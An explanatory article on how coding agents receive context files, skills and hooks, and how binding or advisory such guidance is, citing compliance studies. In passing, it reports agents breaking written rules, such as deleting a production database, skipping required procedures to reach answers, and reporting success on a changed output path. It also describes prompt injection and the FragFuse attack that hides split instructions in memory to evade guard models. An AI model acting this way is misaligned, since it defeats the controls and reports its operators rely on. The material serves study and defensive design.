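# Advisory and mandatory context for language-model agents

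## What an agent is given before it starts work

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. It might fix a bug or reconcile two spreadsheets, using tools that open files, run commands or search the web. Before its first step, the agent usually receives a good deal of text besides the task, such as standing instructions, house rules and procedures for common jobs. Some of this text is advice the agent may set aside, and some is meant to be binding. Software outside the model enforces some of the rules. People write this guidance to improve the agent's work, and it often does, but it can also lead the agent to fail a task it would have finished without it.

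### The harness and the loop

A model by itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input and runs or blocks the tool calls the model generates. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two harnesses for programming.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex runs. The harness sends a prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

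The context is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. Codex builds the first context of a session in a fixed order. A system message, the list of available tools and the base instructions for the particular model come first. Then the harness adds a description of the permissions (which folders the agent may write to and when it has to ask the user), any instructions from the user's own settings, the project's standing instructions, and a note of the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each message also has a role that determines its priority. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and assistant messages.

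The user's request is a very small part of what an agent is given. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a sample Claude Code session in which the user asks for a fix to a login bug. The token counts below are representative. A token is a chunk of text that a model reads or writes, such as a short word or part of a longer one.

| Stage | Text that enters the context | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
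| Before the request | System prompt | 4,200 |
| | Notes the agent saved in earlier sessions | 680 |
| | Working folder, operating system | 280 |
| | Names of extra tools | 120 |
| | Skill descriptions | 450 |
| | The user's personal instruction file | 320 |
| | The project's instruction file | 1,800 |
| The request | "Fix the auth bug…" | 45 |
| During the work | Four source files | 6,900 |
| | Two rules tied to particular files | 670 |
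| | Search results and test output | 1,800 |
| | Reports from an automatic formatter | 220 |
| | The agent's own analysis, edits and summary | 2,200 |

So the model reads 7,850 tokens before it comes to a request of 45. The proportions then shift as tool results pile up. The project's instruction file makes up about 23% of the context at the first step and about 9% by the end of the fix, though nobody has removed a word of it. (Share of the text is not the same as influence, of course.)

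Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the context only grows. Every model has a limit on how much it can read at once, called its context window. Near that limit, the harness compacts the session by replacing the history with a summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then reloads most of the startup text, including the project's main instruction file. But rules tied to particular files are summarized with everything else, and return in full only when the agent next touches one of those files.

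### One sequence of text

The model reads all these parts as a single sequence of tokens. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, the software picks one according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats. Tool calls are also sequences of tokens, generated in the same way. If the instruction file contains the line "Run the tests before committing", then when the agent is about to commit its changes, the model assigns a much higher probability to a command that runs the tests than it would without that line.

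A computer executes each instruction in a program, but nothing in an agent's loop checks whether the agent complied with a line about tests in its instruction file. The line is one influence on what the model does next, along with the request, the source code and the latest error message. Developers train models to follow instructions, and a well-trained model follows most of them, but compliance is not guaranteed. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes the instruction file as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code delivers the file as a user message after the system prompt, and if two rules in it contradict each other, the model may follow either one.

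A hook is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call or after a file edit. The formatter in the sample session is a hook. It tidied the code after every edit, without the model deciding to run it. A hook that runs before a tool call can also block the call, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) describes, and the harness then passes the reason back to the model as text.

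### Context files

A context file contains standing instructions that the harness loads when an agent starts work in a code repository, the shared folder that holds a project's code and its history. The two common names are AGENTS.md, an open format that several harnesses support, and CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic introduced for Claude Code. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as "a README for agents" and shows a sample file with commands for installing dependencies and running tests, followed by a few style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons".

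Real files are longer. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, treated each repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md as one set of instructions and found a median length of 818 words. In an average repository, about 53% of the statements were rules, 30% described the project, and the rest were references, such as commands and pointers to other files. At least one rule appeared in 98.2% of the sets. The rules most often concerned code conventions, building the software and how the agent should work. A language model classified the statements, so the percentages are rough, but the files clearly mix facts with orders.

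Agents draft some of these files themselves. Claude Code and Codex both have a command that makes the agent inspect the repository and write the file, and Zarzycki found the signature of such a command in 15.8% of the sets. Agents on the same project may also read different instructions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files in the same repository and found divergent guidance in 16.1% of the pairs. In Dawarich, an open-source application for location history, AGENTS.md specifies one code formatter and CLAUDE.md another. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, and most projects with both files now point one at the other.

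OpenAI released the AGENTS.md format for context files in August 2025 and has since reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. OpenAI promotes the format, and its count does not show what share of projects use it. Zarzycki's census of October 2026 measured the share with context files among 22,854 public repositories on the hosting site GitHub, all with recent activity and at least 1,000 stars (a star is roughly a user's bookmark). Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. In November 2026, Shanto and colleagues reported higher rates in a sample of 1,000 repositories, 66.2% in the more popular half and 50.2% in the rest. The two surveys do not conflict, because Shanto and colleagues drew their sample from projects that already received code from agents and counted two further file formats.

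### Skills and workflows

A context file loads whether or not the task calls for it, which makes it a poor place for a long procedure that matters once a month. A skill is a reusable package of procedural guidance for one class of tasks. It takes the form of a folder with a file named SKILL.md inside. Here is a short invented one for a bookkeeping agent:

```
---
name: supplier-invoices
description: Enters supplier invoices in the purchase ledger. Use when
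  the user asks to record, import or check invoices from suppliers.
---
PROCEDURE
1. Read the invoice number, date, supplier, net amount and VAT.
2. Look up the supplier's code in references/suppliers.csv.
3. Run scripts/add_row.py to append the invoice to the ledger.

BEFORE YOU FINISH
- Net amount plus VAT equals the invoice total.
- The invoice number appears only once in the ledger.

SUPPORTING FILES
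- references/currency.md: read only if the invoice is not in euros.
```

The lines between the dashes are the name and the description. Everything below them is the body, which here contains a procedure, a validation checklist and a pointer to supporting files. Under the *Specification*, the official definition of the Agent Skills format, a skill loads in three stages. The name and description, about 100 tokens together, load at startup for every installed skill. The body loads only when the agent opens the skill, and the format's guidelines recommend keeping it under 5,000 tokens. Scripts, reference documents and templates load only if the work needs them.

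When a user writes "please enter these four invoices", the agent has only the skill's description. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the system prompt contains the descriptions of all installed skills, and the agent has to judge from them which skill, if any, fits. The descriptions of fifty skills take up about 5,000 tokens, while fifty bodies of typical length would take up about 60,000. In Claude Code, an author can also keep a description out of the context, so that only the user can call up the skill.

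Once the model opens the body of a skill, it becomes part of the context, with the same status as the rest of the text. The script in step 3 of the example is ordinary code that runs exactly as written, but only if the model calls it. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each part of a skill can affect a different part of the work: wording about folders can change where the agent puts its files, installation steps can change the software it runs on, and a checklist adds work.

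A workflow is narrower than a skill. It is an ordered list of steps or subgoals for one task. For example, a workflow might be to open the March folder, enter its four invoices, and send the total to the accounts office. The skill above would work for any supplier's invoice in any month.

There are far more published skills than context files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 skills in a snapshot from spring 2026, with a median SKILL.md of about 1,200 tokens. The previous snapshot, from January 2026, had 37,000. The newer total combines skills from GitHub, online marketplaces and partner organisations. The researchers removed duplicates only within each source, so a skill on both GitHub and a marketplace counts twice. The total also doesn't show how many of the published skills anyone uses.

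### Paired evaluation

None of these figures shows whether the guidance helps. To test that, most studies run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the guidance, and score every run with an automatic checker. This is called paired evaluation, and the runs without the guidance are the baseline.

Li and colleagues built SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks, around this design. For each attempt, the software creates a fresh, isolated copy of the working environment and gives the agent the task. In one condition, the environment also contains a folder of skills. The instructions never name the skill to use, so the agent has to find it, and the researchers rejected any skill that gave away the answer to its task. A fixed set of tests then determines whether the result passes. The researchers aimed for three attempts at each task in each condition for each of 18 combinations of model and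 harness. These included GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, both of which newer models have since overtaken.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) did the same for context files. It compared three conditions: no file, a file the agent had generated, and a file the project's developers had written. It used 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories with developer-written files, which were deleted for the no-file condition. It also used 300 tasks from popular repositories without such files, where only the first two conditions were possible. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, all older than those in SkillsBench.

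The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that satisfy the checker. Researchers give the difference between two pass rates in percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, although it is also a 25% relative increase. Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which divides the rise by the largest possible rise. In this example, that is 10 points out of 60, or about 17%.

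A single difference of this kind can conceal a lot. Call a task a gain if the agent failed it at baseline and solved it with the guidance, and a regression if the reverse happened. With one attempt per task in each condition, the change in the pass rate is

(gains − regressions) ÷ number of tasks

On 100 tasks, 12 gains and 2 regressions raise the average by 10 points, and so do 30 gains and 20 regressions. The average does not show that the guidance broke a fifth of all the tasks in the second case.

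The pairing removes only some sources of error. The software samples the model's output, so two runs of the same task can end differently even when nothing has changed. One failed run with a skill is therefore weak evidence against the skill, and Li and colleagues repeat each task for this reason. Dong and colleagues blame a skill for a failure only if another run passed the same task under otherwise identical conditions, with no skill or a different one. They also compare tokens and running time, since an agent can pass a task but use twice as many tokens or take twice as long.

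Guidance also lengthens the context, and Li and colleagues concede that part of any gain might come from the added length rather than the content. Comparing guidance with irrelevant text of equal length would separate the two effects.

The checker measures only what its tests cover. In the 138 tasks of Gloaguen and colleagues, the tests exercised 75% of the changed code on average. They tested what the code did, so an agent could obey or ignore a rule about single quotes without affecting its pass rate.

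## Advice, binding instructions and enforced constraints

"Run the full test suite before finishing" can be advice, a binding instruction, or a constraint that the software enforces regardless. These differ in whether the agent may depart from the guidance for a good reason, and whether it can depart from it at all. The writer's choice of words determines whether the agent may depart from the guidance, but not whether it can, because only the harness can stop a tool call once the model has generated it.

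| Form of guidance | May the agent depart from it? | Can the agent depart from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in text (advisory context) | Yes, with a reason | Yes |
| Binding instruction in text | No | Yes |
| Enforced constraint | No | No |
| Software warning | Yes, with a reason | Yes, by repeating the action after the warning |

A warning gets the same two answers as advice, but it arrives when the agent tries to act. The harness stops the first attempt, adds a message to the context and lets the action through if the agent tries again. The author doesn't have to rely on a line that the model read two hundred steps earlier.

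The two yes-or-no questions also allow a case in which the agent may depart from the guidance but cannot. Nobody sets out to write such guidance, but an enforced constraint has this effect whenever it blocks a harmless action. This can happen because code enforces the condition its author wrote, which may differ slightly from the one the author intended. The first worked example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* is a hook that blocks any deletion command containing `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and everything in it. In the example, the hook stops the agent from deleting `/tmp/build`, presumably a temporary folder that nobody would miss. The same script allows `rm -fr`, which does the same thing.

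### The test suite in all four forms

For example, an agent might have just corrected a spelling mistake in the README of a repository whose full test suite takes twenty minutes to run.

Suppose a skill for bug fixes contains the line "It is usually worth running the full test suite before you finish." An agent that has only corrected a spelling mistake in a README may skip the tests, since the correction cannot break any code. It would need a much better reason to skip them after changing the payment code. Running the suite after the README correction would not violate the instruction, but it would waste twenty minutes.

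Now the author changes the line to "You MUST run the full test suite before finishing." The README is no longer an excuse for skipping the tests. But the new sentence, like the old one, is only text in the context. It makes the model more likely to run the tests without guaranteeing that it will. Anthropic warns that a Claude model can fail to follow such a rule under pressure, in a long session or in an ambiguous situation. A prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has planted in a file the agent reads, can also lead the model to ignore the rule.

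For the enforced version, Anthropic's reference has a script that fits almost exactly. The author attaches it to the moment when an agent marks a task as completed:

1. The agent calls the tool that marks the task as completed.
2. The harness runs the script, and the script runs the tests.
3. If any test fails, the script ends with exit code 2. (An exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, and Claude Code treats 2 as a refusal.)
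4. The harness leaves the task open and passes the script's message to the model: fix the failing tests first.

The hook runs the tests without the agent having to decide to, and the agent can't skip them because it only edited the README. The requirement is also slightly different, since the written instruction was to run the tests and the hook requires them to pass. If a test was already failing before the agent started, the agent now has to fix it before it can finish, even if its task was only to correct spelling.

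The warning uses a different event, called Stop, which occurs whenever the agent finishes responding. The first time the agent tries to finish, a script returns the message "Please run the test suite before finishing", and the harness continues the conversation. The harness also passes the script a value indicating whether the agent is already continuing because of such a hook. If it is, the script exits without returning the message. The agent can therefore finish after either running the tests or replying that it changed only a README.

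Anthropic recommends the same check for Stop hooks that keep an agent looping. The check ends the loop by letting the agent stop after the hook has blocked it once, so a developer who adds it to a constraint may turn that constraint into a warning without noticing.

An enforced constraint doesn't depend on the model's decisions, but it can still fail for other reasons. After Stop hooks have sent an agent back eight times in a row without a tool call in between, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn, unless the user has raised the limit. If the author mistypes the path to a hook's script, the hook never runs and the action usually goes ahead. The author can set a hook that guards tool calls to block the call if the hook fails. That setting has no effect on hooks that guard completion, because the agent would be unable to repair a broken hook and would never finish.

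By default, Claude Code cancels a hook script after ten minutes and discards its output, and on most events a cancelled hook doesn't block anything. If the test suite takes twenty minutes, the author has to raise the limit, or the task will probably close before the tests finish. Anthropic's *Skills as institutional knowledge*, a lesson in its course for organisations, recommends keeping hooks fast while the agent works and running the full suite when it commits its changes or opens a pull request (a proposal to merge them into the project).

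### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Engineers who write internet standards settled the vocabulary of "may" long before there were agents. The standards appear in documents called RFCs, and one of these, RFC 2119, fixes the meaning of the capitalised words in the others. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, defined them as follows:

- **MUST** marks "an absolute requirement of the specification". REQUIRED and SHALL mean the same.
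- **SHOULD** means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item". Anyone who ignores it has to understand and weigh the full implications first. RECOMMENDED means the same.
- **MAY** marks an item as "truly optional".

MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the corresponding prohibitions.

SHOULD therefore already expresses advice that carries some weight. An agent told that it SHOULD run the tests needs a good reason to skip them. It has one if it changed only the README, but a slow test suite is hardly a good reason after a change to the payment code. An agent told that it MAY run the tests can skip them without a reason. Writers who use SHOULD to mean MAY, or as a polite form of MUST, misstate what they want.

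None of these words limits what a program can do. A program that ignores a MUST does not conform to the standard, and its developers may find out only when it cannot exchange data with other programs.

Bradner also asked authors to use the imperatives sparingly, only where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm, and not merely to impose a preferred method. By that standard, "You MUST run the full test suite" is defensible if broken code would reach customers, but "You MUST search with grep" almost never is, because any tool that finds the right line will do.

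RFC 2119's definitions apply only where a document adopts them, which is why the RFC supplies a sentence for authors to copy near the beginning. If a context file omits that sentence, the model is left to read "should" as ordinary English, in which "you should run the tests" is often an order. An author who wants to distinguish a recommendation from a requirement can spell it out: "Run the full suite unless you changed only documentation, and if you skip it, give the reason in your summary."

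### How developers draw the line

Anthropic's course describes a skill as "a control, though an advisory one", because nothing forces a session to comply with it. It describes a hook as the deterministic layer behind the skill. In the course's example, an insurer's skill for its APIs includes the rule that fields tagged as personal information must never appear in logs or error messages.

In this example, "advisory" means only that the agent is able to break the rule. The rule is worded as "must never" and allows no exceptions, even for good reasons, so in the terms used here it is a binding instruction placed in a skill. Someone who hears that the skill is advisory might conclude that the agent is free to log a customer's name when this would help with debugging, which nobody at the insurer intended.

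The insurer also checks its rule with a script that runs at two points. A hook runs it after each edit to one of the relevant files. If a tagged field, such as `policy_holder_name`, reaches a log, the script returns a message with the file, line and field. Anthropic points out that a hook that runs after an edit cannot undo it, so this message is only a warning, and the agent can fix the line or carry on. The hook also misses edits that the agent makes through a shell command instead of the editing tool, so the same script runs again as a required check on every pull request. There it is an enforced constraint, because code that fails cannot be merged, although the agent can still write the offending line while it works.

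Dividing the work this way is sensible. The text adds little overhead and prevents most violations, the warning arrives while the agent is still working on the file, and the final check does not depend on either.

Not every rule can be written as code. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguished how precisely a policy is defined from how firmly a mechanism enforces it. A simple program can enforce a precise policy, such as a list of forbidden words, but enforcing a vague one, such as "prevent hateful speech", takes another model that sometimes makes mistakes. Baracaldo accepts this soft enforcement for vague policies because nothing better is available.

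Baracaldo objects to precise rules that exist only as requests in the prompt, and calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, an agent deleted a production database although its instructions clearly told it to change nothing. Ordinary access controls could have prevented this, because "no changes to this database" is precise enough for them to enforce. Baracaldo does not object to including the instruction as guidance, only to relying on it for protection.

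By the same test, "run the full test suite" can go into code, but "test thoroughly" cannot. For the second kind of instruction, Claude Code allows a hook to be written as a question, such as whether the agent has completed everything the user asked for, which the harness sends to a Claude model at the fixed point. The trigger is deterministic, so the agent cannot skip the check, but the verdict depends on the model's judgement. When such a hook guards completion, the judging model can also declare the condition impossible to satisfy, and the harness then lets the agent stop. This is a useful safeguard, but it too depends on how well the second model judges. Baracaldo advises against having a model guard itself, and whoever writes the hook can choose a different model for the verdict.

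### Are "rules" files enforced?

Rules in Claude Code are text files in a folder named `.claude/rules/`. The harness does not enforce them, though a reader could easily think it does because Anthropic's summary of the ways to steer Claude Code recommends them "for hard constraints".

According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule without a file path loads at the start of the session with the same priority as the project's CLAUDE.md. In its summary, Anthropic describes such a rule as "mechanically identical" to the same text in CLAUDE.md. A rule with a path loads when the agent opens a matching file. In both cases the harness only adds text to the context. Anthropic also advises authors who want to write "Never do this" that "an instruction is the wrong tool" for something that absolutely must not happen. It recommends hooks and permissions instead, which can allow or deny particular tool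 calls.

A rules file contains binding instructions in text. The term "hard constraint" describes how the author means them. The sample rule, that all handlers in a certain folder must validate their input, is a hard constraint in this sense, but an agent can still write a handler that does not validate its input.

An administrator can install a central CLAUDE.md on every employee's machine, and employees cannot remove it with the setting that excludes individual files. This nearly guarantees that the text reaches the model, though an employee can still start a session with all such files turned off, and the model may not follow the text even when it is loaded. To guarantee compliance, Anthropic refers administrators to managed settings, which the software applies regardless of the model's output and which an employee's own configuration cannot override.

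The position of text in the context makes some difference to how much weight the model gives it. According to Anthropic, text in the system prompt carries more weight than text in CLAUDE.md, but adding instructions to the system prompt makes the model follow each one less strictly.

### Fixed rules and reasons in documents on model behaviour

Developers face a similar choice when they describe how a model should behave across all tasks and users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines fixed rules with defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains this design most fully. There are few fixed rules, and most are prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. For example, a fixed rule prohibits the model from helping a user make a bomb, while a user who asks for a humorous insult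 only overrides a default against abuse.

A model's defaults come in two strengths. The model departs from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to, but it can change its tone and style when it infers from the conversation that the user would like something different.

A default of this kind resembles advice, but it takes another person's wish to override it. An agent can override advice for a reason it finds in the task, whether or not anyone has expressed a wish. The defaults on tone come closest to advice, because the model works out for itself that the default doesn't fit.

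The fixed rules are not enforced constraints, because a model can still break them. "Not overridable" means that no user or developer may lift the rule. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes. Training can lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI also has monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

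Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, mostly explains why a model should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. OpenAI has since moved somewhat in the same direction. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on judgement in unfamiliar situations, changes to some defaults and the removal of most detailed style instructions.

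The best case for rules is that they make behavior predictable and easy to check. Someone reading a log can tell whether an agent ran the test suite, but not whether it weighed the matter well. OpenAI also argues that intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make all the difficult decisions and people would have nothing definite to dispute. The model also has access only to the current conversation and rarely has information about safeguards elsewhere. The same limitation applies to coding agents. An agent may reasonably decide that a small change needs no tests when its context omits the fact that the test suite is the only check before the software goes out to customers that night.

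The first argument for giving reasons is that no author can foresee every situation. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs interpretation and case law to deal with unforeseen cases, and accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters. Rules also go out of date. OpenAI once had to advise its models to show their working before answering a question that needed calculation, but newer models learn this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 it removed outdated guidance for models that did not yet reason before they answered.

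Giving the reason for an instruction helps an agent judge when it applies. Suppose the instruction reads: "Run the full suite before finishing, because the billing code depends on almost everything else, and the tests for the file you changed will not catch a failure there." The agent can then tell that it can safely skip the suite after editing the README, but not after changing one line in a shared settings file, although both changes look trivial. Without the reason, an agent told that it MUST run the suite would do so for both changes, wasting twenty minutes on the README, and an agent told that it SHOULD would have to guess in both cases.

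But giving a model reasons works only as well as the model's judgement. A rule protects against poor judgement but fits some cases badly. The choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A rule is better when a single wrong exception would do serious, irreversible damage, as with the deleted database, and enforcing it in code is better still. Reasons are better when exceptions are common and a wrong one is easy to repair. The two can also be combined. Anthropic advises people who write context files to explain the reasons for their constraints, and a firm rule can include its reason. The agent should then use the reason to work out what the rule covers, not to justify an exception.

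### A MUST that the agent never reads

The definitions so far assume that the guidance has reached the model. Suppose the body of a skill called `release-checks` contains "You MUST run the full test suite before finishing", and an agent fixes a bug without opening that skill. Only the skill's description is in the context, so the instruction has no effect on what the model generates.

The instruction in the skill is still binding, because its author meant it to hold without exception, but it would be odd to say that the agent disobeyed it. A binding instruction in a skill relies on the model to open the skill and then to obey what is inside. Here the agent did not open the skill, so stronger wording in the body would not help. The author could rewrite the skill's description so that it clearly covers bug fixes, or move the instruction to the context file, which loads every time.

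Failures at this step appear to be common. Anthropic's *Debug your configuration* lists the usual causes when a Claude model ignores an instruction: a file did not load, it loaded from an unexpected place, or another file overrode it. Anthropic's course recommends asking for the same task in several different ways to see whether the skill opens each time. Session logs record which skills the agent opened, so a reviewer can distinguish an instruction the model never read from one it read but did not follow.

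Whether a skill's instructions bind the agent also depends on what the skill is for. RFC 2119 notes that the force of its words depends on the status of the document they appear in. A MUST in an optional standard binds only the people who adopt that standard. If `release-checks` is for releases and the bug fix was not a release, the skill's instructions did not apply to it.

Even a constraint enforced by code can depend on the agent's choice to activate it. In Claude Code, an author can define a hook inside a skill, but the harness applies the hook only after the agent or the user invokes the skill. The agent then cannot bypass the hook for the rest of the session. A limit that has to hold in every session therefore belongs in the settings.

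### A task and a skill that name different output paths

A user writes, "Add up the March invoices and save the totals to `out/march.csv`." The agent opens a bookkeeping skill, which contains the line "You MUST save all ledger exports in `exports/`." Both sentences are now in the context, and the agent can follow either.

Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has ranked instructions by authority in the order root, system, developer, user and guideline, where root covers the rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The user's request has a place in this order, but a skill has no fixed place. If the agent opens the skill by reading a file, the text arrives as a tool result. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may treat relevant tool results as having some implied authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Using the skill's folder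 would contradict the user's explicit request, so the agent should save the file to `out/march.csv`.

The definition of advisory context also allows the agent to depart from the skill's guidance when the task gives it reason to, and an explicit path in the task is a very clear reason. The skill's author wrote "all ledger exports" without knowing about this request, and most likely had in mind the many requests in which the user names no folder. The capitalized MUST therefore doesn't override the user's path. It binds the agent in carrying out the skill's procedure, but the whole procedure is still a means of completing the task. Some agents follow the skill anyway.

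The skill author's rule should override the user's request if it is meant to bind users as well, perhaps because `exports/` is on an encrypted drive and the company does not allow customer data anywhere else. But a skill is the wrong place for such a rule. It belongs in a developer message, which outranks the user's request, or in a permission setting that denies writing elsewhere, which would hold even if the model tried to follow the user's request. Under that setting, the agent should tell the user that it could not write to `out/` and ask what to do instead. If it saved the totals in `exports/` and reported success without mentioning the change, the user would look for a file that isn't there.

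## Rules stated in text compared with rules enforced by code

When an agent skips a step, the easiest fix to try is putting MUST in the instruction. A check in code takes longer to write and can block harmless actions, so it is worth adding only if strong wording fails often enough to matter. In tests from 2026, strong wording failed often, though the failure rate varied greatly with the model and with how many of the relevant facts the agent could see.

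### What the word MUST adds

Companies write standard operating procedures for routine work such as classifying dangerous goods or registering patients. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) took a set of these procedures from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of more than 2,000 business tasks with simulated tools, and rewrote them using the RFC 2119 keywords. For example, "calculate the safety data sheet score" became "You MUST call `calculate_sds_label_score`". DeepSeek V3.2 then attempted the tasks with different versions of the procedures.

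| Procedure given to DeepSeek V3.2 | Tasks answered correctly | Answered correctly while following the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original plus a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Rewritten, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The figures are averages over 12 business areas. A run counts as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

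Keywords such as MUST probably had little to do with the rise of almost 22 points. When Schabert and Peters inserted only the keywords in early experiments, the effect was negligible. The rewrite that worked also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, gave the threshold for each decision and explained what to do in unusual cases. Adding a list of tools to the original procedure gained only 0.7 points, so the agent apparently needed to know which tool belonged to which step. The researchers also corrected the rewritten procedures during pilot runs on the same tasks, which may account for some of the gain. None of their four conditions used the full rewrite without its keywords, so the keywords' contribution to the final result is unknown.

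The rewrite also made it easier for the model to skip the procedure. Nearly every correct answer with the original text came from a run that followed the procedure, but with the rewritten text 5.1% came from runs that did not, because it contained enough detail for the model to infer some answers without calling the tools. The problem was much worse in background checks on business customers, where 31% to 49% of the correct answers from each of four models came from runs that bypassed the procedure, even though the text specified exactly which tools to call. A bank that has to prove it carried out its checks could not use those answers.

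Words such as "must" change how a model reads a sentence. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models 445 everyday statements that impose no duty and asked whether each expressed an obligation. GPT-4o judged that 2% did. When the researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", the figure was 98%. One of the paper's examples is "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which is advice rather than a duty. People react to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), the average human rating of everyday statements rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

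Part of this effect may come from the wording of the question. The main prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", linguists' term for language that expresses obligation, and any sentence with "must" in it arguably qualifies, regardless of its subject. But the effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence was an obligation, or whether it required compliance in all cases. GPT-4o and the other models tested are now several generations old, and these models only had to judge the sentences, not act on them.

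On average, the models treated everyday statements as obligations 86% of the time when they contained "must", 83% with "ought to", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". RFC 2119 allows exceptions to SHOULD and none to MUST, but these models hardly distinguished the two in ordinary sentences. An agent may therefore treat "should" as an order even when the writer meant to leave room for judgement. Park and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the models worked examples with the reasoning spelled out, which supports stating the exceptions instead of relying on the verb.

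### Releasing a procedure one step at a time

In the last row of the table, the agent never sees the whole procedure. It has to request each instruction from a server:

1. The agent calls a tool named `run_sop`, and the server returns the first instruction.
2. The agent carries out that instruction, using whatever tools it needs.
3. The agent reports what it did in a structured record.
4. The server returns the next instruction.

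The software enforces only the order in which the agent reads the instructions. Each instruction is still text, and an agent could invent a record of work it never did. In practice this was rare. Schabert and Peters ran the comparison on Ministral 3 8B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. With the full procedure in the prompt, 2.1% to 4.5% of runs reached a correct answer without following it. With step-by-step delivery, 0.2% to 0.3% did. The share of runs that followed the procedure rose from 76–95% to 95–99%.

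Calling half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. When the researchers required every expected tool, step-by-step delivery did slightly worse than the full prompt for GLM 5 (84% against 87%) and Kimi K2.5 (83% against 89%). They also doubt this stricter count, because the benchmark does not list the tools each task really needs.

The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The share of tasks that Ministral, by far the smallest model, answered correctly while following the procedure rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. Most of that gain came from answers it had previously reached by shortcuts. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of overall accuracy. Averaged over all four models, step-by-step delivery gained almost 40 points in an area where agents had often ignored the procedure. It lost almost 22 points in classifying videos, where the procedure is a decision tree and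 the agent needs to look ahead. It also cost two to three times as much.

An agent that sees only the current step cannot notice a mistake in the procedure as a whole. In pilot runs, the customer-service procedure listed its decisions in the wrong order, so the agent marked cases as escalated before considering whether they were resolved. On this procedure, the agent scored 14 points lower when given one step at a time than when given the full prompt. A second agent read the step records, which showed where the runs went wrong, and reordered the decisions in under a minute. This cut the gap to 4 points.

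### How often agents break rules they have read

Baracaldo suspects that "Pretty Please" enforcement is popular because it is easy. Anyone can write any rule in a prompt, even one that no software could check, and the rule will look enforced. Three studies from 2026 measured how often models break such rules.

Conditions for written rules were most favourable in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The rules were precise, such as a ban on transfers above $500, and each violation was visible in a single tool call. One model wrote requests designed to lead the agent into breaking a rule with a tool it had permission to use. Claude Sonnet 5, as the agent, broke a rule in 98.5% of 535 such episodes when it had not seen the rules, and in 14.8% when they were in its context. The written rules therefore prevented about 85% of the violations.

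Shang and colleagues also trained a separate guard, a version of the small model Qwen3-14B that reads the rules and a proposed call and decides whether to block it. The guard let violations through in 8.2% of episodes. This rate is not quite comparable with the rate for the agent that was given the rules, because that agent could revise its calls, while the guard judged a fixed set of calls from an agent that had not been given the rules. Because the guard is also a model, it cannot guarantee that the rules will be followed. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse that got past three similar guards by splitting a forbidden instruction into pieces and hiding them among harmless text in the agent's memory.

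A $500 limit doesn't need a trained guard, because one line of code can enforce it. Every rule in the study had an executable check, which the researchers used to build the test. They trained a guard anyway because real policies are often written in prose, with no code attached, and because a check may need information that is not available before the call. They did not compare the guard with complete checks in code.

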